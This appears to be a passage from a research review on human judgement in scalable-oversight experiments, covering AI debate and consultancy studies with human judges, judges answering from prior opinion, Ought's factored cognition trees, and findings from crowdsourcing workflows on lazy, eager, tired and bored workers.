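The judges in both of these experiments had a lot of practice and usually no opinion about the answer, since the questions were about unfamiliar stories. More recent experiments have used judges who may already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for instance, reports that judges with prior beliefs about COVID-19 were 70.1% accurate with debate.

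*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recruited 507 people through the survey site Prolific to judge debates on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question for three rounds, with a limit of 100 words per turn to keep the judges attentive. Each participant took part in only one session, which prevented contamination but gave them no chance to learn from their mistakes.

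Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) before the debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it, while consultancy made no significant difference. The improvement was statistically significant, but the final result was not clearly better than guessing, since the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

This is far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much the newer online participants' effort or lack of training mattered. The earlier judges had quotations that software had checked against the story. The newer participants had to judge competing claims about the real world, and the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic.

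More confident participants were again right more often. Among participants who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. Participants who had been less confident before the debate seemed to gain slightly more from it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also put some participants into groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, to discuss the debate for three to ten minutes. The share of these participants with the right answer went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. Combining separate verdicts by vote looked more useful. When the researchers formed groups from existing data and weighted each vote by the participant's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

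## When participants answer from their own opinion

In the October 2026 debate experiment, 45 of the 92 people who judged a debate alone started with a false general belief about the topic, and 25 of those 45 still gave the wrong answer afterwards. Those 25 may have read the whole debate and found the wrong side more convincing, or they may have answered from the opinion they already had, which would be substitution of judgement.

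### What substitution looks like

A participant may answer the main question instead of doing the assigned step. For example, a judge in Ought's claim-tree experiment might have to assume that a reviewer calls a film the best of the year. The judge might rate the root claim, that the reviewer recommends the film, at only 20% because they doubt that the reviewer liked it. To detect this, researchers could show other judges the same root claim with irrelevant subclaims. The average rating should fall sharply if judges are doing the assigned step, but barely change if they are answering the main question.

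Participants may also use outside knowledge that the step excludes. A judge who has seen the film about the activists may remember that they are in their twenties, and reject the claim that they are in high school even though the quotations shown make it look likely. That judge gets the right answer, so accuracy figures can't reveal the problem. The written explanations might, if they include facts the judge wasn't shown. Ought published its judges' explanations with their ratings, so researchers could still search them for such facts.

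A participant may also judge by a personal standard. OpenAI's rules required judges to decide a debate by its final round, but a judge might choose whoever made the better case overall. The winner is usually the same under both standards. To tell which one a judge used, researchers would need transcripts in which the debater with the better overall case loses the final round.

### Asking for an opinion before showing the evidence

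Experimenters can test for prior opinion by showing participants a claim on its own and asking how likely it is to be true. When Ought did this with its film-review claims, the median rating was 50% and judges guessed 20 of 51 correctly. Random guessing would get 20 or fewer right about 8% of the time. Ought took the result as confirmation that judges had no strong prior beliefs that could have influenced their ratings.

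The result does not establish Ought's conclusion, because the median would also have been 50% if half the judges had answered 5% and the other half 95%. Judges with strong opinions unrelated to the truth would also have guessed badly. The conclusion is still plausible for this material, because few people have an opinion about what Roger Ebert wrote about a particular film.

On a contested subject, people do have opinions, and Ought's wording would let them in. Judges of a subclaim had to say how likely it was given the quotations. By Bayes' rule, the answer depends on what the judge believed beforehand:

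odds after reading = odds before reading × *L*,

where *L* is how many times more likely the quotations are if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two judges agree that *L* is 3. One starts at 50%, which is odds of 1, and ends at odds of 3, or 75%. The other starts at 10%, which is odds of 1/9, and ends at odds of 1/3, or 25%. They disagree widely about the claim although they read the evidence in exactly the same way, and neither has departed from the step.

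Judges' own opinions hardly matter with film reviews, if every judge starts near 50%. With vaccines or abortion, researchers would have to ask each judge for a rating before and after the evidence and compare the odds. A judge who goes from 10% to 25% has used the quotations, and one who stays at 10% has either ignored them or found them worthless. A bare-claim test on a separate group can't show how an individual judge responded to the quotations, because it only describes the claims.

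### Judges with views on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The judges assessed whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of either debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind. Only language models judged the study's claims about climate change, so it has no evidence about people with opinions on the climate.

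Debate raised accuracy from 64% to 71% among mainstream judges and from 62% to 69% among sceptical ones. Both groups gained about seven percentage points, so the sceptics were no harder to correct.

The paper reports that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. The mainstream gap is larger mostly because consultancy lowered those judges' accuracy from 63% to 56%, while it raised sceptics' accuracy from 59% to 64%. A statistical test of whether the two groups responded differently to the two protocols was inconclusive (*p* = 0.13).

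The judges' general views had surprisingly little effect on their first answers. Mainstream judges began only two to four points ahead of sceptics. For example, someone who trusts masks may reject the claim about cloth masks because it sounds like an attack on masks in general. Knowing a judge's general views is therefore a poor substitute for asking about the claim itself.

Judges' confidence in their first answer mattered more. When a judge started out wrong, debate led them to the right answer 62% of the time if their confidence was low (up to 40 out of 100), but 33% of the time if it was high (70 or more). Confident judges may not have listened, or they may have listened but needed stronger evidence to change their minds.

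The consultancy sessions show when it paid to hold on to an opinion, because the consultant argued for a randomly chosen side:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The same answer | 90 | 18.9% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |

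When the consultant disagreed with them, judges gave up 75% of their wrong answers and 51% of their right ones. They could partly tell good arguments from bad, but their accuracy across these 223 sessions still fell from 63% to 59%, so they would have done slightly better by never changing their minds. The judges were right more than 60% of the time before they heard anything, and the consultant was right half the time, so when they disagreed, the judge was usually right.

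Even here the two groups differed. When the consultant disagreed with them, mainstream judges' accuracy fell by 13 points, while sceptics' accuracy rose by almost six, since distrusting an adviser helps when the adviser is often wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a stricter test, in which the researchers wrote the questions so that a false general belief would suggest a false answer. For instance, a person who thinks nobody has confirmed that other stars have planets will probably doubt that a telescope confirmed one in 2023. General and specific beliefs matched about two-thirds of the time.

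Among judges with a false general belief, 20% had the right answer before the debate and 44% had it after. Among the other judges, the share rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was statistically significant by itself. The first group seems to have gained more, but it also had more mistakes to correct. In that group, 13 of the 36 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one (36%), compared with 6 of 18 in the other group (33%). The comparison is rough because the numbers are small, but it shows no sign that a false general belief made people less willing to change a wrong answer.

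### Rating arguments about politics

Debate judges have to say which answer is right, but judging a step of a claim tree is closer to rating an argument. Psychologists have studied how people's opinions affect such ratings. The main work is a paper in *Cognition* by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann of University College London.

*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) summarises three experiments in which participants rated how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States. They then rated the quality of an argument about each claim. Good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones had flaws such as restating the claim or appealing to its popularity. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but agreement with the conclusion affected their ratings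 roughly three times as much as quality did.

In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, and the results were the same. This matters to anyone who wants to ask judges for their opinion in advance, because being asked might encourage them to rely on it.

In the third experiment, some arguments contradicted themselves. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version whose conclusion matched their own politics. The evidence was the same in both, so it can't explain the difference.

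The effect of belief isn't always three times that of quality, though. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports how 152 Americans rated arguments on a six-point scale. Going from one end of the belief scale to the other changed the rating by 1.95 points. Good arguments scored 0.79 points higher than self-contradictory ones and 1.45 points higher than ones that only cited an authority. Belief therefore had 2.5 times the effect of quality in the first comparison and 1.3 times in the second, where people rated the bad argument lower.

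These figures also compare people at opposite extremes. The ratings of two people whose beliefs differed by one point on the seven-point scale would differ by only about 0.3 points, which is less than the gap between a good argument and either kind of bad one.

Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments...*, ran the experiment closest to Ought's task. They asked the 112 participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, which shouldn't depend much on whether participants agreed with it. Belief still changed the ratings by up to 1.2 points, compared with 0.68 for argument quality.

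In both experiments, participants' beliefs shifted their ratings of good and bad arguments by similar amounts. Participants with strong opinions could still tell good arguments from bad ones, so they were reading the arguments and not just voting for their side.

The researchers suspected that when people agree with an argument, they think of other supporting facts and count those as part of it, which would be a subtle use of outside knowledge. To check, they gave participants a surprise memory test, expecting them to "recognise" statements that fitted their beliefs even if they hadn't read them. The effect of beliefs on memory varied between arguments, so the test didn't support this explanation.

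Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues point out that letting a prior belief affect the rating need not be irrational. If an argument relies on a surprising statistic, somebody with good reasons to doubt the conclusion also has some reason to doubt the statistic. Letting that doubt lower the rating is sensible for a person reading alone, but in a claim tree another judge may be assigned to check the statistic. If the first judge also marks the argument down because of the statistic, the same doubt counts twice.

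### When the step itself is wrong

Participants are sometimes right to override a step. In the frog example, the participant who does the division may know that the fluid in a frog's body makes the result too high. If they do the division as told, they pass the error on.

Correcting the number without saying so is risky too. If the participant reduces the answer by 40% to allow for everything that isn't a cell, and the person who asked the question also knows about the fluid and takes off another 40%, the final figure is 36% of the original instead of 60%. It would be better to return the quotient with a note about the fluid.

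False premises cause a similar problem. A participant asked why a reviewer disliked a film's ending may discover that the reviewer liked it. An obedient participant will keep looking for a complaint and may well return a mildly critical sentence. Replying that the reviewer liked the ending is much more useful to whoever asked, even though it doesn't answer the question. A judge who can only pick an answer or enter a percentage can't send that reply.

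It's harder to say how often people are right when they override what they have been given. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four questions each about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants could question a language model after learning that it was right most of the time but not always. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

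The participants scored 71%, while people who accepted all of the model's original answers would have scored 75%. The participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but their overall score implies that they also missed about 100 of the 576 that it had got right.

These numbers give a simple condition for when overriding pays. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the given answer is wrong, *h* the share of those that participants put right, and *f* the share of right answers that they spoil. Overriding raises accuracy if

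*eh* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

Here *e* is 0.25, *h* is about 0.38 and *f* is about 0.18, so participants gained nine percentage points and lost 13. If the model had been wrong 40% of the time and the participants had been just as good at spotting errors, they would have gained about four points overall. The habit can therefore help in a poor protocol even if it does harm in a good one.

Recchia and colleagues read the conversations behind the 72 successes. In 40 of them, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In 20, the model's replies had supported the right answer, so participants had nothing to override. Six participants had learned nothing useful, four had apparently chosen the opposite of what they meant, and one had broken the rules by asking an outside source. Only one reported already knowing the answer. Most of the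 real corrections therefore came from checking the model's answers. This doesn't show that knowledge is useless, because the questions were meant to be hard for people without special training.

Participants' own knowledge probably played a larger part in an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people helped by a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions people were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. Part of the success may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

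Answering from their own opinion is a good way for participants to get questions right. But it undermines an experiment meant to show whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, because it works only where the participants know something the system doesn't. This is the best argument against letting participants use their own knowledge, even when it improves the answers. An experimenter may conclude that a protocol works when the participants have been making up for its faults.

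### Telling helpful overrides from harmful ones

Researchers could ask participants for both the answer the step calls for and the answer they believe. Comparing both with the truth would give *h* and *f* directly. Ought's judges gave only one rating per step, so if any of them substituted their own view, nobody can recover the rating they would otherwise have given.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether participants are judging the reasoning, because someone who rejects every unwelcome conclusion will sometimes be right. A better test would include both sound and faulty steps, with each kind leading to some conclusions the participant likes and some they dislike. A participant whose overrides are useful will object to faulty steps whatever the conclusion, while one answering from opinion will object to unwelcome conclusions even when the steps are sound. The experiments on political arguments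 suggest that most people would probably do some of both, so researchers would have to measure how much.

Participants can often spot a false premise from a single workspace, because the text on the screen contradicts the question. But whether a subquestion is worth asking depends on the rest of the tree, which they can't see, so someone who answers a "better" question instead is guessing about other people's work. An objection is also more useful if it comes with a reason. The next participant can check whether a frog's body contains fluid, but can do little with a rating of 10% from someone who just didn't believe the claim.

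## Doing too little or too much in crowdsourcing workflows

Participants who answer from their own opinion at least care about the question, but many people doing paid tasks online only want to finish. Others are so keen to help that they do more than the step requires. Researchers who study crowdsourcing, which means giving work to large numbers of people over the internet, described both habits eight years before Ought's first experiments.

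A crowdsourcing workflow has much in common with factored cognition. A requester, who pays for the work, divides a job into small tasks for strangers to do, and software passes the results from one worker to the next by fixed rules. The pay is usually low. When Aniket Kittur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected 13,449 Mechanical Turk listings in February 2010, the most common payment was three cents.

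Crowdsourcing workflows differ from factored cognition experiments in some ways. Crowd workers often know the overall goal. Somebody who shortens one sentence may see the whole paragraph and know that the writer wants it shorter. Workflows also tend to have a few stages planned in advance, whereas a tree of subquestions can keep growing. Most requesters want a good product, so they don't mind if workers use outside knowledge.

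### The lazy worker and the eager one

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2010) presented *Soylent*, an add-in for Microsoft Word that sends a writer's text to workers on Mechanical Turk, who shorten or proofread it. They dealt with more than 10,000 workers during the project and found, as a rule of thumb, that about 30% of results from open-ended tasks were poor.

In one test, workers had to proofread an error-filled paragraph from a school essay about *Of Mice and Men*. One worker inserted a single letter to correct the spelling of "comradeship", the only word that the worker's browser would have underlined, and left the other errors alone. Bernstein and colleagues call this kind of worker a Lazy Turker.

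The Eager Beaver, by contrast, does too much. One worker, asked to reword a phrase in the same essay, put ten adjectives in a row where the sentence needed one. This made the sentence ungrammatical and left the writer to choose between the adjectives. Other eager workers add comments or reformat the document.

Lazy and eager workers may be reacting to the same problem. Both want to show that they have done the job, but an instruction like "proofread this paragraph" doesn't specify how much work is enough. Lazy workers stop after the first visible change, while eager workers keep making changes. In factored cognition, doing too much can be as harmful as doing too little. If a participant is asked for the volume of a frog's cell and also works out the number of cells, the next person gets two numbers and may not know which to use.

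The two characters come from the researchers' impressions, and Bernstein and colleagues didn't count how many workers fitted each. They did measure something similar in a test where ordinary users wrote their own requests, such as changing a story to the present tense. On average, 88% of workers understood the request and made a good-faith effort, but only about 71% of results were flawless. If the other 12% of workers all returned flawed work, they account for 12 of the 29 percentage points of flawed results, and the remaining 17 came from workers who understood the request and tried to fulfil it but made small mistakes, such as leaving one verb in the past tense.

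Requests with two parts caused particular trouble. One asked for a picture and proof that its licence allowed free use. Workers read far enough to learn that they needed a picture, found one, and stopped without providing the proof.

### One paragraph in three stages

Soylent's remedy, called Find-Fix-Verify, gives three groups of workers narrower jobs. Suppose a museum wants to shorten this notice:

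The museum will have to close on Monday. The roof is leaking, so several rooms are unusable. Visitors with tickets for that day can use them later in the week.

In Soylent's Find stage, ten workers each mark at least one phrase that could be shorter, and a phrase goes forward if at least 20% of them mark it. If six workers mark "is going to have to", four mark "Due to the fact that", and one marks "at this point in time", the first two phrases go forward. The third is just as wordy, but it stays in the text because only one worker marked it.

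In the Fix stage, three to five workers rewrite each phrase. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only the sentence that contains the phrase. For the first phrase, they might suggest "must", "will" and "is obliged, compelled and required to". For the second, one worker might suggest "Because", while another deletes the phrase and leaves two sentences joined by a comma.

In the Verify stage, three to five new workers vote on the suggestions. Workers who wrote a suggestion for the paragraph cannot vote. The voters should reject the string of synonyms and the faulty comma, and perhaps also "will", which loses the idea that the museum has no choice. Using "must" and "Because" shortens the notice from 48 words to 40.

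A lazy worker in the Find stage may mark only the easiest phrase, but nine other workers are also looking for problems. In the Fix stage, a lazy worker can't switch to an easier problem, because other workers have already chosen which one to fix. Bernstein and colleagues separated Find from Fix for this reason. An eager worker can't rewrite the whole notice, and voters can reject a suggestion that changes too much.

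The 20% rule works best for obvious problems. If each of ten workers marks a phrase with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two mark it is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹.

A phrase that 30% of workers would mark therefore goes forward 85% of the time, compared with 26% for a phrase that only 10% would mark. If Soylent accepted phrases with a single vote, one eager worker could send half the paragraph to the next stage.

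### What the voters caught

Soylent cut five test documents to between 78% and 90% of their original length. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average. The work took a median of about two minutes, but workers took another 18.5 minutes to find and accept the tasks.

The voters were less reliable than the design requires. Of 126 suggested cuts, 37 led to grammatical errors. The voters removed 19 of those, but also 15 of the 89 grammatical ones. Of the 92 suggestions left, 18 were ungrammatical, so the share of bad suggestions fell only from 29% to 20%. The voters misjudged 33 of the 126 suggestions, or 26%, which is only slightly better than the writers' error rate of 29%.

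Workers did better at proofreading. They found 33 of the 49 errors in the test documents and corrected 29, even though 28 of their 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical. Bernstein and colleagues concluded that workers are much better at checking than at writing, which was also one of Ought's reasons for switching to factored evaluation. The evidence that checking is easier comes mainly from the proofreading vote, in which workers chose the best of several corrections and so only had to recognise one good one. In the shortening vote, they had to flag every bad suggestion.

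Some workers still did the minimum within the smaller steps. In all four cases where workers found an error but didn't correct it, the same phrase contained another error, and they fixed only the more noticeable one.

Splitting the work also created some new errors. In one sentence, a worker cut a remark in brackets while another worker cut the main phrase that the remark belonged to. Each cut made sense alone, and neither worker could know about the other's. The stages also make it hard for a skilled editor to improve a paragraph by reorganising it. Bernstein and colleagues didn't give the same paragraphs to workers as a single open-ended task, so their results don't show how much the three stages reduced laziness or excess.

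Narrow tasks don't always keep people within their instructions. For *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback using Linguistic Analysis, Crowdsourcing* (2025), crowd workers sorted sentences from software users' feedback by the kind of quality they described. Their accuracy was 63% and 72% when the work was split into two consecutive tasks, compared with 55% for a single combined task. But workers often read more into the categories than the definitions allowed. Some defended their wrong answers to test questions, so they were clearly making an effort even though they weren't quite following the instructions.

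Splitting may also help less than it appears to from these figures, because sentences wrongly discarded in the first task never reach the second. If workers had a 63% chance of correctly keeping a sentence about quality in the first task and an independent 72% chance of categorizing it correctly in the second, only 45% of such sentences would end up in the right category.

### Workers who did the splitting and merging

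In Soylent, the designers decide how to divide the work. CrowdForge, a system that Kittur and colleagues presented in 2011, leaves part of that decision to workers. To produce an article about New York City, one worker writes an outline. Other workers each look up one fact for one heading. Another worker turns the facts under each heading into a paragraph, and the software combines the paragraphs.

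Kittur and colleagues made five articles this way, using an average of 36 tasks and $3.26 per article. They also paid eight workers $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Other workers rated the group articles slightly higher, at 4.01 out of 5 against 3.75. The group articles also varied less in quality and were much longer, averaging 658 words against 393. The workers paid about $3 to write a whole article apparently stopped sooner, so part of the group's advantage may be that each person had only a little work to do.

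The weak point was the outline, which a single worker wrote and nobody checked. One of the five articles got a bad outline, which affected every later step. Later workers could hardly repair it, because their job was to find a fact for a given heading, even an unsuitable one.

Kittur and colleagues then tested a way to repair outlines. Twenty workers each wrote an outline for an article about the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Twenty others each combined three of these into a new outline, using anything from the three but adding nothing. Other workers who compared original and combined outlines preferred the combined one 61% of the time. Under the rule against additions, eager workers can't add too much, and a lazy worker who copies the best of the three outlines does no harm.

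Some jobs were too big for anyone to accept. Kittur and colleagues wanted a table comparing cars for a suburban family. They got one for $3.70 by dividing the work into 54 tasks, but they couldn't get any worker to produce such a table alone, even when they offered more than they had paid the whole group.

The hardest test was to write a news story about a paper in the journal *Science* on how social influence makes songs popular. Workers first had to read the paper and report the one thing a general reader should know, but this was too much for them. After several attempts, the researchers gave them only the abstract, with another abstract and the news opening written from it as an example. This worked much better. Four expert raters gave the openings average scores from 1.25 to 6.25 out of 7, and a professional journalist was impressed that most workers had found the main point.

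No worker mentioned the paper's other important finding, that it is very hard to predict which songs become popular. The workers may not be to blame, since one of the paper's authors remarked that many professional reporters had missed it too. But the researchers had needed 31 kinds of task and about $100 to get this result. Much of the effort went into finding tasks small enough that people would do them properly.

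Turkomatic, which Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann presented in 2012, gives workers more freedom by letting them divide a task into smaller ones, which other workers can divide again, much as in Ought's question trees. When nobody supervised the workers, their plans were only partly successful. Results improved substantially when requesters watched the plan develop and stepped in to change tasks, correct answers or ask for new ones.

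Such plans can easily go wrong. Suppose a worker planning a weekend in Chicago creates the task "find a hotel". A stranger who sees only those three words doesn't know the city, the dates or the budget. Including these details takes time and doesn't help the first worker. A lazy planner might avoid a difficult task by splitting it into two vague ones, while an eager planner might choose the hotel and leave the next worker with nothing to do.

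A requester can repair such a plan because they know what the trip is for, but factored cognition is supposed to work without such a person.

Some work is also hard to divide. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) examines people who write long example conversations for AI systems that answer questions from documents. The opening question could be a separate task for outside workers, but the study recommends leaving all the later turns to experts. Even when a job divides well, smaller pieces create more places where the whole job can fail. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) points this out about teams of AI agents, though it also notes that narrower subtasks are more reliable individually.

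### Giving workers the rest of the story

A worker can follow every instruction and still fail for lack of context. *Context Trees* (Verroios and Bernstein, 2014) gives the example of a detective story in which two police officers are accused of leaving a man to die in a burning flat. One officer says the man's forehead was cold, and the other says it was warm. The man was already dead, and his skin felt different to them because one had just been touching a hot wall and the other had been patting snow on somebody's burns.

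Suppose a worker has to rate the importance of the passage with the snow but sees only a few paragraphs around it. The passage looks like routine first aid, and the worker can't tell that it solves the mystery, however carefully they read.

Verroios and Bernstein had workers summarise a 4,193-word story, split into 29 pieces, without anyone having to read all of it. Each worker in the first round summarised four neighbouring pieces. The next workers voted on the best summaries and combined three groups at a time, and later rounds repeated this until one summary covered the whole story. The process then ran back down this tree of summaries. Workers read the summaries leading from the top to their own part, described the most important event in each piece below, and rated its importance from 1 to 7.

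Requiring workers to describe the event guards against minimal effort, since this is hard to do without reading. People also tend to overrate whatever they have just spent time on. To limit this, the software divides each rating by the worker's highest rating and multiplies the result by the score of the larger part that the piece belongs to. If that part scored 0.5 and a worker rates its three pieces 3, 3 and 6, the pieces score 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A scene therefore can't score higher than its subplot, even if a worker rates everything 7.

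The researchers tested this on the story and on a 104-minute film, using the rankings of four experienced freelancers as the standard. For picking out up to eight of the film's most important scenes, context trees were three to four times as precise as workers who saw only four scenes each. For the story, they were about 50% more precise in choosing up to eleven passages. In most comparisons, context trees came close to workers who had seen everything.

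Context trees were also the most expensive method. They cost $210 for the film, compared with $80 for paying workers to watch all of it, and $70 for the story, compared with $40. Letting people see the whole thing was cheaper and at least as accurate at these lengths. Verroios and Bernstein had much longer material in mind, such as a ten-season television series, but they didn't test the method on anything that long.

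A simpler version gave workers only the top summary before they rated individual pieces. It did almost as well as the full method for the story but clearly worse for the film, where one summary left out too many details. So a short overview can supply much of the missing context, at least for a short text.

Factored cognition may not be able to use the same solution. In Ought's claim-tree experiment, a summary of the film review might have stopped judges from believing that the activists were in high school, but it would have counted as contamination. If a malicious expert wrote the summary, they would also have a strong reason to leave out the one detail that matters. The workers who summarised the detective story had no reason to mislead anyone.

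In *Dropping the Baton?*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) studied how errors arose and spread as 325 crowd workers passed material up through a series of linked steps to investigate a fictional terrorist plot. The amount and quality of the material workers received both affected how well they did. The researchers suggested adding a path back down, as in a context tree, so that later conclusions could help correct earlier work.

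### When the plan itself is wrong

An overview helps workers understand a plan, but doesn't allow them to change it. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, argue that this is a basic limit of crowdsourcing workflows. In their study, fixed workflows helped teams of online workers coordinate as they built websites, but often kept them from adapting when the plan turned out to be unsuitable. 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), a page of study notes on this research, adds that workers couldn't switch to better alternatives they had found, and that the structure encouraged them to think about their own part instead of the final product.

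Suppose a designer finishes the layout of a web page, and a programmer then discovers that the client's text is three times too long for it. Because the designer's stage is over, the programmer can either squeeze the text in, which follows the plan but produces a bad page, or redesign the page without permission. In Soylent, a worker who made the second choice would be called an Eager Beaver, but this project may need the redesign.

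Fixed plans can also save a lot of time. In 2014, several of the same researchers tested teams of paid experts who worked through linked tasks with planned handovers. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues) reported that these teams needed about half the working time of teams that managed themselves. The two findings are compatible because people who don't have to negotiate who does what can work faster, as long as the plan suits the job. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) described a later system by the same group that replaced the fixed sequence with roles, teams and a hierarchy so that people could change the plan as they went along.

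The objection applies more to some factored cognition experiments than to others. Judges of claim trees couldn't change the plan at all. Participants in a question tree could change it below their own question but not above it.

1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists several proposed remedies. Workers could have a "panic button" to report that a task needs changing, or could send work back to an earlier stage. A project manager could deal with these reports. Requesters could also explain the whole workflow to all workers, so they understand how their decisions affect the people after them.

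Factored cognition rules out explaining the whole workflow to workers, but it could allow a panic button for reporting problems. Lazy workers could use the button to avoid a hard step, and eager ones could use it to question every instruction. Someone would have to read each report and decide whether the problem was real.

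## Fatigue, boredom and the use of chatbots in paid piecework

Ought's published reports describe haste, mistakes and a tree that never finished, but contain no measurements of fatigue or boredom. For example, Ought didn't report whether judges' ratings got worse over time. Its contractors in 2019 averaged only two and a half hours a week, perhaps because some were bored, or just because they were busy elsewhere.

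Researchers have learned about tired and bored workers mainly from crowdsourcing sites, where people label pictures or check short answers for a few cents. These findings probably apply best to claim-tree judges, who did the same narrow job repeatedly, and less well to people who had to invent questions. Workers paid by the piece also earn more by rushing, whereas Ought's contractors were paid $25 an hour, so they had no such reason to hurry and could even earn a little more by working slowly.

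### Smaller pieces, slower work, fewer mistakes

Splitting a task can make it easier to concentrate on. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, had 110 people do arithmetic, sorting or transcription. In one version of the arithmetic task, participants added up ten prices on a receipt in one go. In the other, they saw one price at a time and kept a running total. Everyone did both versions of their task, with and without interruptions. The interruptions were small sums that popped up about every ten seconds and blocked the screen until solved.

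People made fewer errors when the task was split. For uninterrupted arithmetic, the error rate estimated from a statistical model was about 10% with the whole receipt and 5% with single prices. On average, 77% of participants found the split version easier. But it took longer, partly because people had to type ten running totals instead of one sum. Interruptions slowed people down when they added up a whole receipt but made little difference when they saw one price at a time, although the evidence for this pattern across all three tasks was weak.

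This supports the idea that small steps are easier on the person doing them. It doesn't show that factored cognition would have the same effect, because each participant did all the pieces alone and in order, so nobody had to understand a stranger's question. The session also took less than half an hour, which is too short to wear most people out.

### Do people get worse over weeks of the same work?

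Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found that the accuracy of Mechanical Turk workers hardly changed over time, though the researchers had expected it to fall. They analysed about nine million contributions by workers who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's answers, for up to nine months. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. The workers also got faster. A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%.

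In the image descriptions, the share of two-word phrases that weren't repeats fell from 82% to 78%, one small sign that people were falling into a routine.

These workers weren't typical, though. Only 657 of the 2,674 people who described images did at least 100 tasks, so the comparison leaves out anyone who got bored and quit early. Those who stayed could rest whenever they liked, since they had two and a half hours for a task that took about four minutes. A participant with 90 seconds for a workspace in a one-hour session can't rest at will.

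Hata and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,134 workers, varying how accurate the work had to be to be accepted. Workers didn't try harder when the standard was high or relax when it was low. Those who fell short of a high standard tended to leave. An experimenter who sets a strict standard may therefore see average quality rise even though no participant has improved.

Short breaks can keep workers on a task longer. For *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2013), Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues gave 270 workers at least an hour's worth of one of three tasks. Some got no breaks, some got a comic to read, and some got a game in which they could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds. The regression results imply that workers rating Wikipedia articles did roughly three times as much with the game as without breaks, and more than four times as much with the comic.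 When workers had to decide whether two database entries described the same thing, only the comic helped. On a quick image-labelling task, the game more than halved the amount of work people did.

The same team published a fuller study, *And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015). According to a reader's notes on the study, *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, diversions came about every ten minutes and workers could skip them. On the Wikipedia task, retention was about 20% higher with either a game or a story told in instalments. In an experiment with 680 people, De Groot and Gadiraju (2024) found that giving workers a customisable avatar also increased retention.

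Breaks might help Ought keep enough people to finish a large tree, but people who stay longer don't necessarily pay more attention. Neither study of breaks found a significant change in accuracy, so there's little reason to expect breaks to improve the answers.

Changing the subject might relieve boredom while slowing judges less than changing the type of work would. Ought already had to move judges between trees to avoid contamination. Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016), in *Chain Reactions*, found that people did simple writing tasks faster after another task of the same type. A judge who rates a subclaim about one film and then a subclaim about another gets some variety without learning a new job.

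### Working without knowing why

Telling workers the purpose of their work is a common remedy for boredom, but it is difficult in factored cognition because participants aren't supposed to know what the rest of the task is. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) tested how much knowing the purpose matters. They hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India to mark 90 cells in a medical image, and didn't reveal that this was an experiment. They told one group that the work would help researchers identify tumour cells, and thanked them for it. They asked a second group to mark "objects of interest" without explaining why. They gave a third group no explanation either, and told them that their work would be thrown away.

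| Result | Purpose explained | No purpose given | Work thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled at least five images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
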